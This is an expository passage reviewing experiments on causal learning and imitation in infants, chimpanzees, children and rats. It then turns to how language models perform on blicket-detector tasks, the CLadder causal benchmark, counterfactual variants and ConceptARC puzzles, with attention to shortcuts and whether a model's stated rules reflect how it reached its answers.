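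So far, whether a study finds imitation in newborns has depended heavily on which laboratory ran it. *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 comparisons from 26 papers. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, between medium and large by the usual convention, but results varied widely between studies. Davis and colleagues tested thirteen features of method that earlier reviewers had blamed for failures to find imitation, including the length of the demonstration and whether the baby sat in a padded seat. None of these explained the variation, but the research group did. Six of the sixteen groups consistently found imitation and the rest did not. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if researchers had left small studies with null results unpublished.

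Davis and colleagues allow that the successful groups may share an effective technique that nobody has identified. Their analysis could easily have missed one, because more than half of the studies left out details such as whether the baby had already seen the experimenter's face. All seven researchers had also worked on the 2016 study, and attachment to an earlier finding can affect sceptics as much as believers. But the same evidence is consistent with flexible analysis and selective publication having produced the average effect. Even the 2018 reanalysis supports only the claim that babies respond to tongues, and one matching gesture is not enough to show imitation.

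### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing climber

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested how babies judge others' actions by showing them a wooden circle with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle up to the top, and in another a square pushed it back down. When the babies could reach for either the triangle or the square, nearly all took the triangle, which had helped. The result seemed to show a good deal of understanding, because to see the triangle as a helper, a baby needs some idea of what the climber wants, and perhaps of what would have happened without the push.

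Hamlin and her colleagues had checked whether the babies simply preferred upward movement. But Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed another difference, which Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The climber bounced when it reached the top, but never bounced in the scene with the hinderer. In 2012 they varied the bouncing separately from the helping and found that the babies' choices followed the bouncing. Babies chose the helper when the climber bounced only at the top, and the hinderer when it bounced only at the bottom. When it bounced in both scenes, they split evenly.

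Hamlin replied in 2015 that Scarf's puppets differed from hers in ways that could have stopped babies from recognising the climber's goal. For example, her climber's eyes had pointed steadily up the hill. This could explain why the babies in Scarf's study ignored the helping. In 2024 the ManyBabies consortium published a larger test from 37 laboratories, in which about 49% of the babies chose the helper. Babies may still tell helping from hindering in some way that their reaching does not reveal, but the original finding can no longer support the claim that they do.

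### The head and the lamp

Nobody disputes that children imitate by their second year, so the question with older infants is what their copying shows. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király studied this in 2002 with 14-month-olds, who watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, as if cold. When given the lamp, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free pressed it with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

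Gergely and colleagues called this *rational imitation*. On their account, an infant who sees the blanket understands that the adult used her head because her hands were busy, so the infant uses her own free hands. When the adult could have used her hands and chose not to, the infant supposes that using the head must have some advantage and copies her, even though the action is unnecessary. This would involve a counterfactual question about a person, namely what the adult would have done otherwise. The imitation would be weaker evidence of how infants understand the lamp.

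Two simpler explanations have since emerged. In one, Markus Paulus and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that infants have to lean on their hands to get their heads down to the lamp. The adult with free hands leaned the same way, so infants could match her posture to a movement of their own, but they had no matching movement for an adult clutching a blanket. The team tested 95 infants in five conditions that varied the adult's posture and the reasonableness of her action separately, and found that copying depended more on posture.

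Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket distracted infants from the head movement. When they changed how much the surroundings stood out in each condition, the original pattern reversed. That change should not affect an infant who reasons about the adult's choice. The motor and attention accounts may not both be right, but either would undermine the inference from selective copying to reasoning. Gergely's experiment changed what the adult had a reason to do, her posture and what there was to look at, all at the same time.

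### The clear box and the opaque box

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten devised a cleaner test of selective copying in 2005. A person showed young chimpanzees how to get food from a box with a stick. Some actions were useful, such as opening a door at the front and pushing the stick in, while others were useless, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, revealing the barrier that stopped the stick from reaching the food from above.

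The chimpanzees tended to copy the whole sequence with the opaque box, but with the transparent one they often left out the useless actions and went to the door. The demonstrator's posture and movements were the same for both boxes, so the motor explanation does not apply. There is also no reason to expect a distracted animal to forget mainly the useless actions.

Selective copying is better evidence of a causal model than faithful copying. An animal could reproduce the whole sequence by replaying a recording of the demonstrator's movements, even if the recording contained no information about what each movement does. Block's machine could do this too. To leave out the unnecessary steps, and to do so only when the inside of the box is visible, an animal needs information about which actions the result depends on. It has to predict what will happen if it performs a sequence that nobody has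 shown it.

A chimpanzee would behave the same way if it had learned only that a stick has no effect unless it touches something, and that rule is much less than a structural causal model. The experiment supports the claim that chimpanzees have information about the effects of actions, which is the kind of information a transition model contains. It does not test whether they could work out, after a successful attempt, what would have happened had they left the door shut.

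### Why children copy what they know is useless

Horner and Whiten gave the same boxes to three- and four-year-old children, who copied the useless actions with the transparent box as well as the opaque one. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*, and it complicates any simple rule for inferring causal knowledge from copying. Such a rule would imply that the chimpanzees understood the box better than the children did, although children of that age know that a solid barrier stops a stick.

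One explanation is that children form mistaken beliefs about the cause when they watch an adult act deliberately. Derek Lyons and colleagues argued for this in 2007, after finding that children kept copying useless steps even when experimenters had trained them to spot such steps and told them to leave the steps out. Ben Kenward and colleagues tested the idea in 2011 by asking children about the actions. Most five-year-olds did not describe the useless action as necessary for getting the reward, though most did describe a necessary action that way. The children seem to have treated the useless action as part of how the task is supposed to be done. Adults over-imitate too, in some experiments more than children do, and this is unlikely to be because they understand the boxes less well.

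Faithful copying is also often sensible. A child who can't see into a box doesn't know which steps matter, and if an adult seems to know what she is doing, the fact that she performs a step is good evidence that it matters. Daphna Buchsbaum, Alison Gopnik and colleagues found in 2011 that preschoolers were more likely to copy a whole sequence from an adult who claimed to know how a toy worked than from one who said she had no idea.

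An observer can therefore learn much more from selective copying than from faithful copying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children who know a step is useless still copy it 60% of the time, and children who don't know copy it 95% of the time. If a child copies the step, the odds that she knows it is useless are multiplied by 60/95, or about 0.6, which is very weak evidence that she doesn't know. If she leaves it out, the odds are multiplied by 40/5 = 8, which is strong evidence that she has causal information, provided that she doesn't leave out useful steps just as often.

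### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy applied the contrast to AI in 2023. They argued that language models, like faithful copiers, are good at passing on what people already know and worse at discovering anything new. To test this, they set problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one, a person must draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. The ruler is most often associated with a compass, but only the teapot can be used to draw the circle.

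Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and adults 96%. GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, only 9%. Guessing among three objects would give 33%, so the older model was systematically choosing something else, as one would expect if it relied on which objects usually go together. When asked which objects belonged together, GPT-4 scored 83% and the children 88%.

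The models tested were from 2022 and 2023, so the results do not show how models from late 2026 would do. GPT-4 came out less than four months after text-davinci-003, so the gap was already closing quickly. The comparison was also uneven because the children watched animations while the models read descriptions.

A right answer would not establish much by itself, because people have written about tracing round cups and plates, and a model could arrive at the teapot by approximate retrieval from such text. A harder test would give the teapot a square base and the stove a loose round ring, and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. A system that has information about why the teapot worked should now choose the stove.

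## Experiments on learning cause and effect in children, rats and language models

Learners may already know about a familiar task such as tracing round a teapot, a language model from reading and a child from experience. It therefore helps to study how they learn about a new cause using a machine they have never encountered. Since 2000, developmental psychologists have used the *blicket detector*, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Blickets look like other objects, so learners have to work out which ones they are from what happens when objects are put on the box.

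With such a machine, an experimenter can also ask for an intervention that the learner has never seen. If somebody pushes down the needle of the barometer described earlier, a learner that only associates low needles with storms will expect a storm. A learner with a causal model won't, because the needle's position no longer depends on the air pressure.

The two learners make the same predictions while they only watch, but their predictions differ the first time somebody pushes the needle. The intervention has to be new, because after enough pushes the associative learner will have formed a separate association between pushed needles and dry weather.

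### Which objects are blickets?

Associative learning is a serious rival explanation because children are capable of it from a very early age, as the review *Causal learning in children* points out. Its simplest form is counting how often an object and the music occur together. A more powerful form is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed for animal conditioning. Each object has a strength V, and after every trial the strength of each object on the machine changes by

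ΔV = k(λ − ΣV),

where λ is 1 if the machine plays and 0 if it doesn't, ΣV is the total strength of the objects on the machine, and k is a learning rate. The table applies both rules to four sequences of events, with k set at 0.3.

| What the child sees | B's successes | Strength of B | What follows if any blicket works the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works alone, B fails alone, A and B work together twice | 2 of 3 | 0.29 | B is not a blicket |
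| A works alone three times, B fails alone once and then works twice | 2 of 3 | 0.51 | B is probably an unreliable blicket |
| A and B work together, A fails alone | 1 of 1 | 0.30 | B is a blicket |
| A and B work together, A works alone | 1 of 1 | 0.30 | B may or may not be a blicket |

Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and colleagues compared the first two sequences in 2001. In the first, A *screens off* B, which means that once we know whether A is on the machine, B makes no difference. Three- and four-year-olds called B a blicket less often in the first sequence than in the second, and two-year-olds also succeeded at a version of the task. B's record is the same in both sequences, so the children were not just counting. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule also gives B a lower strength in the first sequence, so the rule could explain their answers.

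The last two sequences are harder for that rule to explain, because it changes the strength only of objects that are on the machine, so testing A alone cannot change the strength of B. Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik reported in 2004 that children nearly always called B a blicket when A failed alone. When A worked alone, four-year-olds called B a blicket only about 13% of the time, and three-year-olds about half the time. Psychologists call this drop *backward blocking*, because later evidence about A changes what the earlier success implies about B.

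Some later associative rules let the strength of an absent object change, and these can also produce backward blocking. Sobel and colleagues therefore kept the sequence the same and varied how common blickets were. They first showed children a dozen other blocks, of which either two or ten worked the machine. If a fraction p of blocks are blickets, the chance that B is one after A and B work together is 1/(2 − p). Once A has worked alone, it explains the earlier success, and the chance for B falls back to p. That chance should fall from 55% to 17% when blickets are rare, but only from 86% to 83% when they are common. Four-year-olds called B a blicket about 25% of the time when blickets were rare and 81% when they were common. Three-year-olds did not make this distinction.

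A single calculation about causes can explain the children's judgements, whereas an associative theory would need several mechanisms, adjusted to fit the results. An associative theorist could say that children who had seen ten blocks work expected more of every block, but this would not explain why they were so sure about B when A failed alone. Gopnik and Schulz (2004), in *Mechanisms of theory formation in young children*, take evidence of this kind to suggest that young children can make inferences consistent with causal Bayes nets, which are graphs of causes and effects with probabilities attached.

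### Stopping the machine

In those experiments, the children only had to name the blickets. In another experiment from 2001, Gopnik and colleagues put B on the machine, and nothing happened. They took B off and put A on, which started the music, and then put B back beside A while the music played. They asked three- and four-year-olds to make the machine stop, which nobody had shown them how to do. The children tended to take off A.

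A habit can't explain this, because the children had never been rewarded with silence for removing an object. An association can explain it if we add a rule such as "to get rid of something, remove what goes with it". The experiment therefore shows that the children could use what they had learned to choose a new action, as a transition model would allow, but not that they represented A as the cause.

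Two-year-olds can evidently predict one event from another without treating the first as a way to produce the second. In one experiment, they watched a block slide into a base, after which a toy plane connected to the base lit up. They learned to look towards the plane in anticipation but did not push the block themselves to set it off, whereas children of nearly four did. The two-year-olds succeeded if a person had moved the block or if the experimenter described the events in causal language.

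### Rats that sounded the tone themselves

Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested for the same distinction in rats in 2006. They first trained the rats with a light followed by a tone, then with the same light followed by food. According to the researchers, this teaches a rat a causal graph with arrows from the light to the tone and from the light to the food, but no arrow between the tone and the food. A rat that hears the tone can then infer that the light came on, and so expect food.

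For the test, a lever was added to the cage. Some rats sounded the tone by pressing the lever, which adds an arrow from lever to tone. Other rats heard the tone whenever a partner pressed its lever. A rat that has just pressed the lever knows why the tone sounded, so the tone is no longer a sign of the light or of food. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this to ringing your own doorbell, where the chime isn't evidence of a visitor. As Blaisdell and colleagues had predicted, rats that produced the tone put their noses into the food trough less than rats that only heard it. A simple association between tone and food does not predict this difference.

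Dominic Dwyer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the first group visited the trough less because pressing the lever left them less time for it, an explanation known as *response competition*. They repeated the experiment and found that these rats did keep pressing during the tone. They also found similar differences in two control procedures where Blaisdell and colleagues had found none. In one, the tone had come before the light and the light before the food. If tones cause lights and lights cause food, a tone should lead to food whether or not the rat produces it, so the causal explanation predicts no reduction in trough visits.

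Bowers and Timberlake point out that the causal theory doesn't specify which training produces which graph, so its defenders could accommodate both sets of results. But if the theory doesn't specify this, the control procedures didn't test it.

They propose a third explanation, based on the natural order of a rat's feeding behaviour. A hungry rat searches, then noses into crevices, then grabs and bites a prey-sized object, such as a lever. One group therefore heard the tone while grabbing, when rats briefly stop nosing, and the other group could hear it at any moment. On this *behaviour-systems* account, the first group was most interested in food at that point, whereas on the causal account its expectation of food had fallen.

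To decide between the three explanations, Bowers and Timberlake ran the test with 20 rats and recorded their behaviour continuously, not just from the start of the tone. They found the same reduction during the tone. But in the ten seconds before it, the rats that were about to press had nosed the trough more than their partners. Neither a lower expectation of food nor competition from the lever predicts this earlier peak. During the tone, the pressing rats were also at the far end of the cage at least as much as their partners, which is unexpected if the lever was keeping them from a trough a few inches away.

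The strongest evidence comes from the partners, whose own lever presses made no sound. Their nosing also rose before a press and fell below its usual level around it, so rats evidently show this pattern even when there is no tone to explain away.

The original argument also has a logical problem. The tone is evidence of the light only if the rat doesn't know whether the light came on. The light was plainly off during the test, so under the proposed causal graph the tone should not have made either group expect food. One could instead suppose that an unseen event causes both the tone and the food, but the researchers meant to teach a different model.

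The new study has only ten rats in each group, and the curve that best fitted its data had five adjustable parameters, while the others had one to three. Bowers and Timberlake rightly do not conclude that rats can't reason about causes, but the earlier experiment no longer provides good evidence that they do. A better test would sound the tone just after a lever press for both groups, so that they heard it at the same point in the feeding sequence, and vary only whether the rats had reason to think the press had caused it.

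### Any blicket or all of them

Researchers began giving blicket problems to language models in 2022. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) described a striped machine and a dotted machine that followed different rules, and asked which of them a new machine resembled. Under one rule, any blicket makes the machine play, and under the other, it plays only if all the blickets are on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models of the time, GPT-3 and PaLM, could not work out the causal structure from such descriptions. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), children who could play with a real machine explored it about equally under both rules, taking an average of 12.45 actions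 when all the blickets were necessary and 12.39 when any would do.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game so that models could experiment too. A model could put objects on the machine or take them off for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. Across models and prompts, accuracy was lower when the machine switched on only with all the blickets on it.

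The "all" rule is inherently no harder than the "any" rule, because the two are mirror images. One can find the blickets under the "any" rule by trying each object on an empty machine, and just as fast under the "all" rule by starting with every object on the machine and taking each off in turn. A program that always chose the most informative action needed 14.6 steps on average for the "any" rule and 12.7 for the "all" rule. The models' difficulty therefore came from how they explored and what they assumed. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them this program's observations, the models did better, but most still fell short of perfect accuracy, and GPT-4o still did worse with the "all" rule.

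Human adults make a similar mistake. In a task that Christopher Lucas and colleagues introduced in 2014, people first see evidence about a machine's rule and then see new objects on the same machine. Object A fails to start the machine alone three times, B also fails alone, and A and C work together, with or without B. Nobody tries C alone. A is a blicket if the machine needs two blickets, but not if one is enough. Four-year-olds who had just seen that the machine needed two objects tended to say that A was a blicket. Adults tended to say that it wasn't, and so did most of the language models.

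Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the machine. They differ only in the function that combines the causes. Someone who assumes the wrong function can therefore miss an arrow, as the adults did with A.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) let adults experiment for themselves and gave six models the same task, with the word "nexiom" in place of "blicket". The table gives the percentage that identified both the rule and the exact set of objects.

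| | Any object is enough | All are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46 | 4 |

Experimenting helped the adults. With the "all" rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests found the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched somebody else's. Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models still lag behind the best human explorers, but they define the best humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and needed about as many tests to succeed. The percentages make its lead look more certain than it is, because its 24 runs with each rule used only six arrangements of objects, four times each.

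### Whether prompting removes the bias

The bias remained when GX-Chen and colleagues tried several standard prompts, including ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning or self-criticism. The gap between the rules disappeared when they had the model list many different hypotheses, treat them all as equally likely and choose actions to eliminate as many as possible. The models could evidently handle the "all" rule once they had considered it, so their failure was largely one of performance rather than competence.

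Another prompt, adapted from research on people, tells the model to make its next test the opposite of the last in some respect. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to run only tests that one's current guess would pass. On blicket problems that included a third kind of rule, the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86% when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered it from 64% to 56% when the model did not. The scoring was also lenient, since a right guess on any of up to 45 turns counted even if the model later abandoned it. More tellingly, models that Jhaveri and colleagues had trained to test this way on number puzzles also improved on blicket problems, so what they had learned was not specific to either task.

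For at least one model, the standard task has become too easy to reveal a bias. Alderete and colleagues report that agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every run under both rules. The agents' instructions named the two possible rules, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the prompt. The paper is under review, and its researchers are affiliated with Amigo AI, the company whose additions to the agent are being evaluated, but the agent also solved every run without those additions.

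Language models share some other human errors. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the data did not establish that a treatment worked, and every model tended to infer an effect anyway. The paper takes this as support for the view that models merely reproduce causal language. That doesn't follow, because people make the same error and we don't conclude that they merely reproduce causal language.

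The resemblance to people does not hold for *explaining away*, the inference Blaisdell tested in rats, in which one cause becomes less likely once another accounts for the effect. People make this inference too weakly. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, found explaining away in GPT-4o and Claude but not in GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro. When *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people, most did not share this weakness. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models pick up adult biases from human text, but nobody has tested this by changing the training text, and it would not explain why models pick up one bias and not another.

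### Familiar puzzles with unfamiliar answers

Descriptions of blicket experiments have been published for 25 years, and a language model's training data probably includes many of them. The model can't have memorised the answer to a particular run, because the experimenter chooses the blickets at random. With four objects and two rules there are 32 possible answers, so a high success rate also rules out guessing. But the model may have learned from the descriptions that two rules are likely and that one should test objects singly and then in combination, and it can still use this if the objects are called nexioms.

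A language model that uses this knowledge to eliminate hypotheses still ends up with a causal model of the machine, at least in its written notes, because the remaining hypothesis predicts what will happen when any set of objects is put on the machine. It is uncertain whether the language model could have thought of the hypotheses itself. A four-year-old who works out that a machine needs two objects (a conjunctive rule) has presumably done so without reading about such rules.

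One way to find out is to use a rule that the instructions leave out. Alderete and colleagues changed the rule partway through a run without telling the agent. When the new rule required only one object, the agent without additions answered correctly in 79 of the 81 runs where it had seen evidence after the change. When the new rule required three objects together, it was right 80% of the time. This task is less familiar than the original but not wholly new, because published psychological tests have long used sudden rule changes.

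The agents did worse when the right objects worked the machine only 70% of the time, and 73% to 77% of their answers were correct. Researchers could also use such a machine to test counterfactual reasoning separately from knowledge of the rule. After seeing A and B fail, a learner would have to work out what that failure implies about the machine's hidden condition at that moment, then judge whether C would have worked instead.

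## Causal and counterfactual questions put to language models

The answers to most causal questions have already been written down, unlike the answer to which objects will activate a new blicket machine. A language model that correctly replies that temperature falls with altitude may have inferred this from an internal model of the atmosphere, or it may be repeating one of the many statements of the fact in its training text. Researchers have therefore looked for questions whose answers can't be in a model's training text, and have asked models to explain how they reached their answers.

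### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models only recite causal facts. By the causal hierarchy theorem, a network trained only on records of events should fail at questions about interventions, yet language models often answer them correctly. They attributed this to the text the models learn from, which also includes statements about causes by people who already know them.

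In their example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, presumably because both depend on wealth. In a simplified version, a country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and meets a second condition, and wins many prizes if it is rich and meets a third. Each of the three conditions holds independently with a probability of one half. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate do. Someone with only these records might expect a country made to eat a lot of chocolate to have a 50% chance of winning many prizes. The correct figure is 25%, and anyone who has read that wealth explains the pattern can work it out.

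Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the model's training error. Proving this would take three steps, and they acknowledge that the first two are arguably infeasible. These are tracing where the causal facts in the training text came from and showing that those facts were the best answers by the training measure. They tested only the third step, whether models give the right answers.

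On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45%, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-3 got every question right after seeing worked examples, and GPT-4 did so without them. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen an earlier version of their questions. But GPT-4, given worked examples, also answered correctly when the causes were invented things such as "quab" and "blaong", and it could not have learned what a quab causes from any text. Even if it had learned only a verbal formula for chains of causes, applying that formula to new terms takes more than reciting a fact.

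The argument therefore shows that right answers don't prove that a system has a causal model, but not that a system can't learn one from text. If text reports the results of experiments, the hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent a network from learning what interventions do, just as it doesn't prevent a student from doing so. Zečević and colleagues also say that language models cannot be causal, partly because their design does not specify structural equations. But a network can learn to compute things its designers did not write into it, and whether it has done so is an empirical question. If the conjecture is right, models should fail on questions whose answers have never appeared in any text.

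### Questions with calculated answers

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a benchmark designed to supply such questions. A program picks a causal graph and probabilities, calculates the answer to a question at one of Pearl's three levels, and puts the problem into English. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a set of 10,000 of these problems as highly challenging for language models. Here is an invented problem in the same style:

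Soil affects whether a gardener uses fertiliser and whether a plant thrives. Fertiliser also affects whether the plant thrives. On good soil, plants thrive 80% of the time without fertiliser and 90% with it. On poor soil, the figures are 20% and 40%. Half of all plots have good soil. Gardeners fertilise 20% of the good plots and 80% of the poor ones. Does fertiliser increase the chance that a plant thrives?

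Only 50% of the fertilised plants thrive, compared with 68% of the others, because gardeners mostly fertilise poor soil. To find the effect of an intervention, we weight each type of soil by its share of all plots:

P(thrives | do(fertiliser)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(thrives | do(no fertiliser)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The correct answer is yes. The question supplies the causal model, so a correct answer is evidence that a system can calculate with a causal model, but not that it already had a causal model of gardens.

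Early language models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new problems with the same program and tested old and recent models on them. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features such as question length, the presence of certain words and a few of the numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for all problems and for two of the ten types.

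| | All problems | Collider bias | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5, no extended reasoning | 81.4 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extended reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 | 93.4 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |

The random forest's score is a reason for caution, because a random forest cannot reason about causes. Many of the problems about interventions can be answered with a shortcut. In the fertiliser problem, the first two percentages are 80 without fertiliser and 90 with it, so someone who only noticed that the second was higher would also answer yes. A better problem would make the shortcut fail. For example, fertiliser could lower a plant's chances on good soil from 80% to 70% but raise them on poor soil from 20% to 60%. With half the plants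 on each soil, the overall chances would still be higher with fertiliser (65% against 50%), but the shortcut would give the answer no.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the leading models have most likely seen CLadder problems in training and learned such patterns. Some results in their own table fit this explanation poorly. Collider-bias problems have the easiest shortcut, since the answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not", yet GPT-5.6 Sol got just 70% of them right. The random forest did no better than guessing on the counterfactual problems, where both recent models scored over 90%. The known shortcuts don't explain those scores, though the models may have found subtler patterns.

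In another test, Clarke and colleagues removed information that a proper calculation needs. Leaving out the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they left out some or all of the probabilities, which made the problems unsolvable, the models still scored 61% to 71%. This is good evidence that the answers can be guessed. It is weaker evidence about how models answer complete problems, because someone who could do the calculation would also fall back on common sense if the numbers were missing and they had to answer yes or no.

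The models' sensitivity to irrelevant words is harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 answered one problem correctly in all 100 runs, but almost always got it wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It got a nearly identical problem right only 8% of the time. A system calculating from the probabilities should give the same answer with or without that word.

Clarke and colleagues also report that every commercial model they tried scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark of counterfactual questions. They take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't transfer. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is much better than GPT-3.5 at CLadder's counterfactuals, so it is odd that the two do equally badly on CounterBench. A fault in the answer key or the scoring could produce the same result, so somebody should check for one before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

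### Changing the facts and keeping the reasoning

Another approach is to change one assumption of a familiar task. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models tasks such as adding numbers in base nine, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. The method of carrying digits is the same, but almost all the sums in the training text are in base ten. The models often did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones.

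Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did something similar with letter puzzles. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "bcd" change to? Normally the answer is "bce", but in an alphabet where "e" and "m" have swapped places, it is "bcm". According to the summary of this and a related study in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the variations made GPT-3 and GPT-4 less accurate but did not affect people.

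That gap may have closed for some tasks. CLadder includes one set of problems whose causal relations contradict common sense and another that uses nonsense words. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 95.2% on the first and 94.1% on the second, about the same as on ordinary problems. Both sets have been public since 2023, so the model may have trained on them, but it was at least not relying on common-sense knowledge of causes to answer.

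Irrelevant content sometimes affects people's answers too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, a drink or dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", which 79% of people chose when it was coffee but fewer than 1% chose when it was stew. Over all the scenes, people averaged 71% correct, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

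People who got a scene wrong tended to get it wrong again later, so their errors were not just lapses of attention. Some may have assumed that the writer would mention the stove only if it was heating the stew, which would be a sensible way to read a story. The same explanation could apply to the models, many of which made the same mistakes. If a change of dish can mislead people who understand how stoves work, a model's failure after such a change doesn't prove that it lacks a causal model.

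Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off small components of several open models. Disabling those most sensitive to irrelevant content made the models' answers less like people's, while disabling those most sensitive to the structure of the scene had much less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching. However, this evidence is about what makes models resemble people, and the most accurate models, which nobody looked inside, resembled people less.

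### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to solve puzzles from ConceptARC and state the rule behind each solution. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers compared the models' results with those of people in an earlier study, who had seen the puzzles as images.

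The team then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was *intended* if it used the idea the puzzle was about, *unintended* if it fitted the examples for some other reason, and *incorrect* if it did not fit them. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples by coincidence but produced the wrong grid for the test.

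When o3 and Gemini solved a puzzle from text, they stated the intended rule about 72% of the time, and Claude did so 80% of the time. People did so 91% of the time, excluding the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If those count as failures, the figure for people falls to 74%, so the size of the gap between people and models depends on what the people who gave no clear rule had in mind. Still, people gave a clearly unintended or incorrect rule for only 7% of their correct answers, compared with 27% for o3.

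Accuracy alone would have given the wrong impression of some models, in opposite directions for text and images. The table compares the percentage of grids each model got right with the percentage of all puzzles for which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The models could use Python in both conditions. The rule figures for text are calculated from the researchers' breakdown.

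| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

In the text version, each colour is a digit from 0 to 9. The digits are arbitrary labels, but they give a model extra patterns to find, such as "the outlier always has the higher number". Some of these patterns lead to the right grid, so accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended rule. Accuracy did not overstate this for Claude, which often stated the right rule but misapplied it.

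When given images, the models frequently misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. These errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model could therefore recognise that it should remove the top and bottom objects and still draw the wrong grid. Somebody who looked only at the grids would have mistaken this failure of performance for a lack of competence.

People saw images, and they might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that other researchers had treated high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the scores alone don't support that conclusion. The same check would be useful for causal questions, which ConceptARC doesn't test, because a right answer to those can also come from an unintended rule.

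### What a stated reason is worth

The results depend on whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule described the accompanying grid in 92% to 98% of cases. A match is better evidence that the model used the rule when the grid is wrong, because many rules lead to the right grid but few lead to any particular wrong one. Even so, a model could produce a grid by some other method and then describe it.

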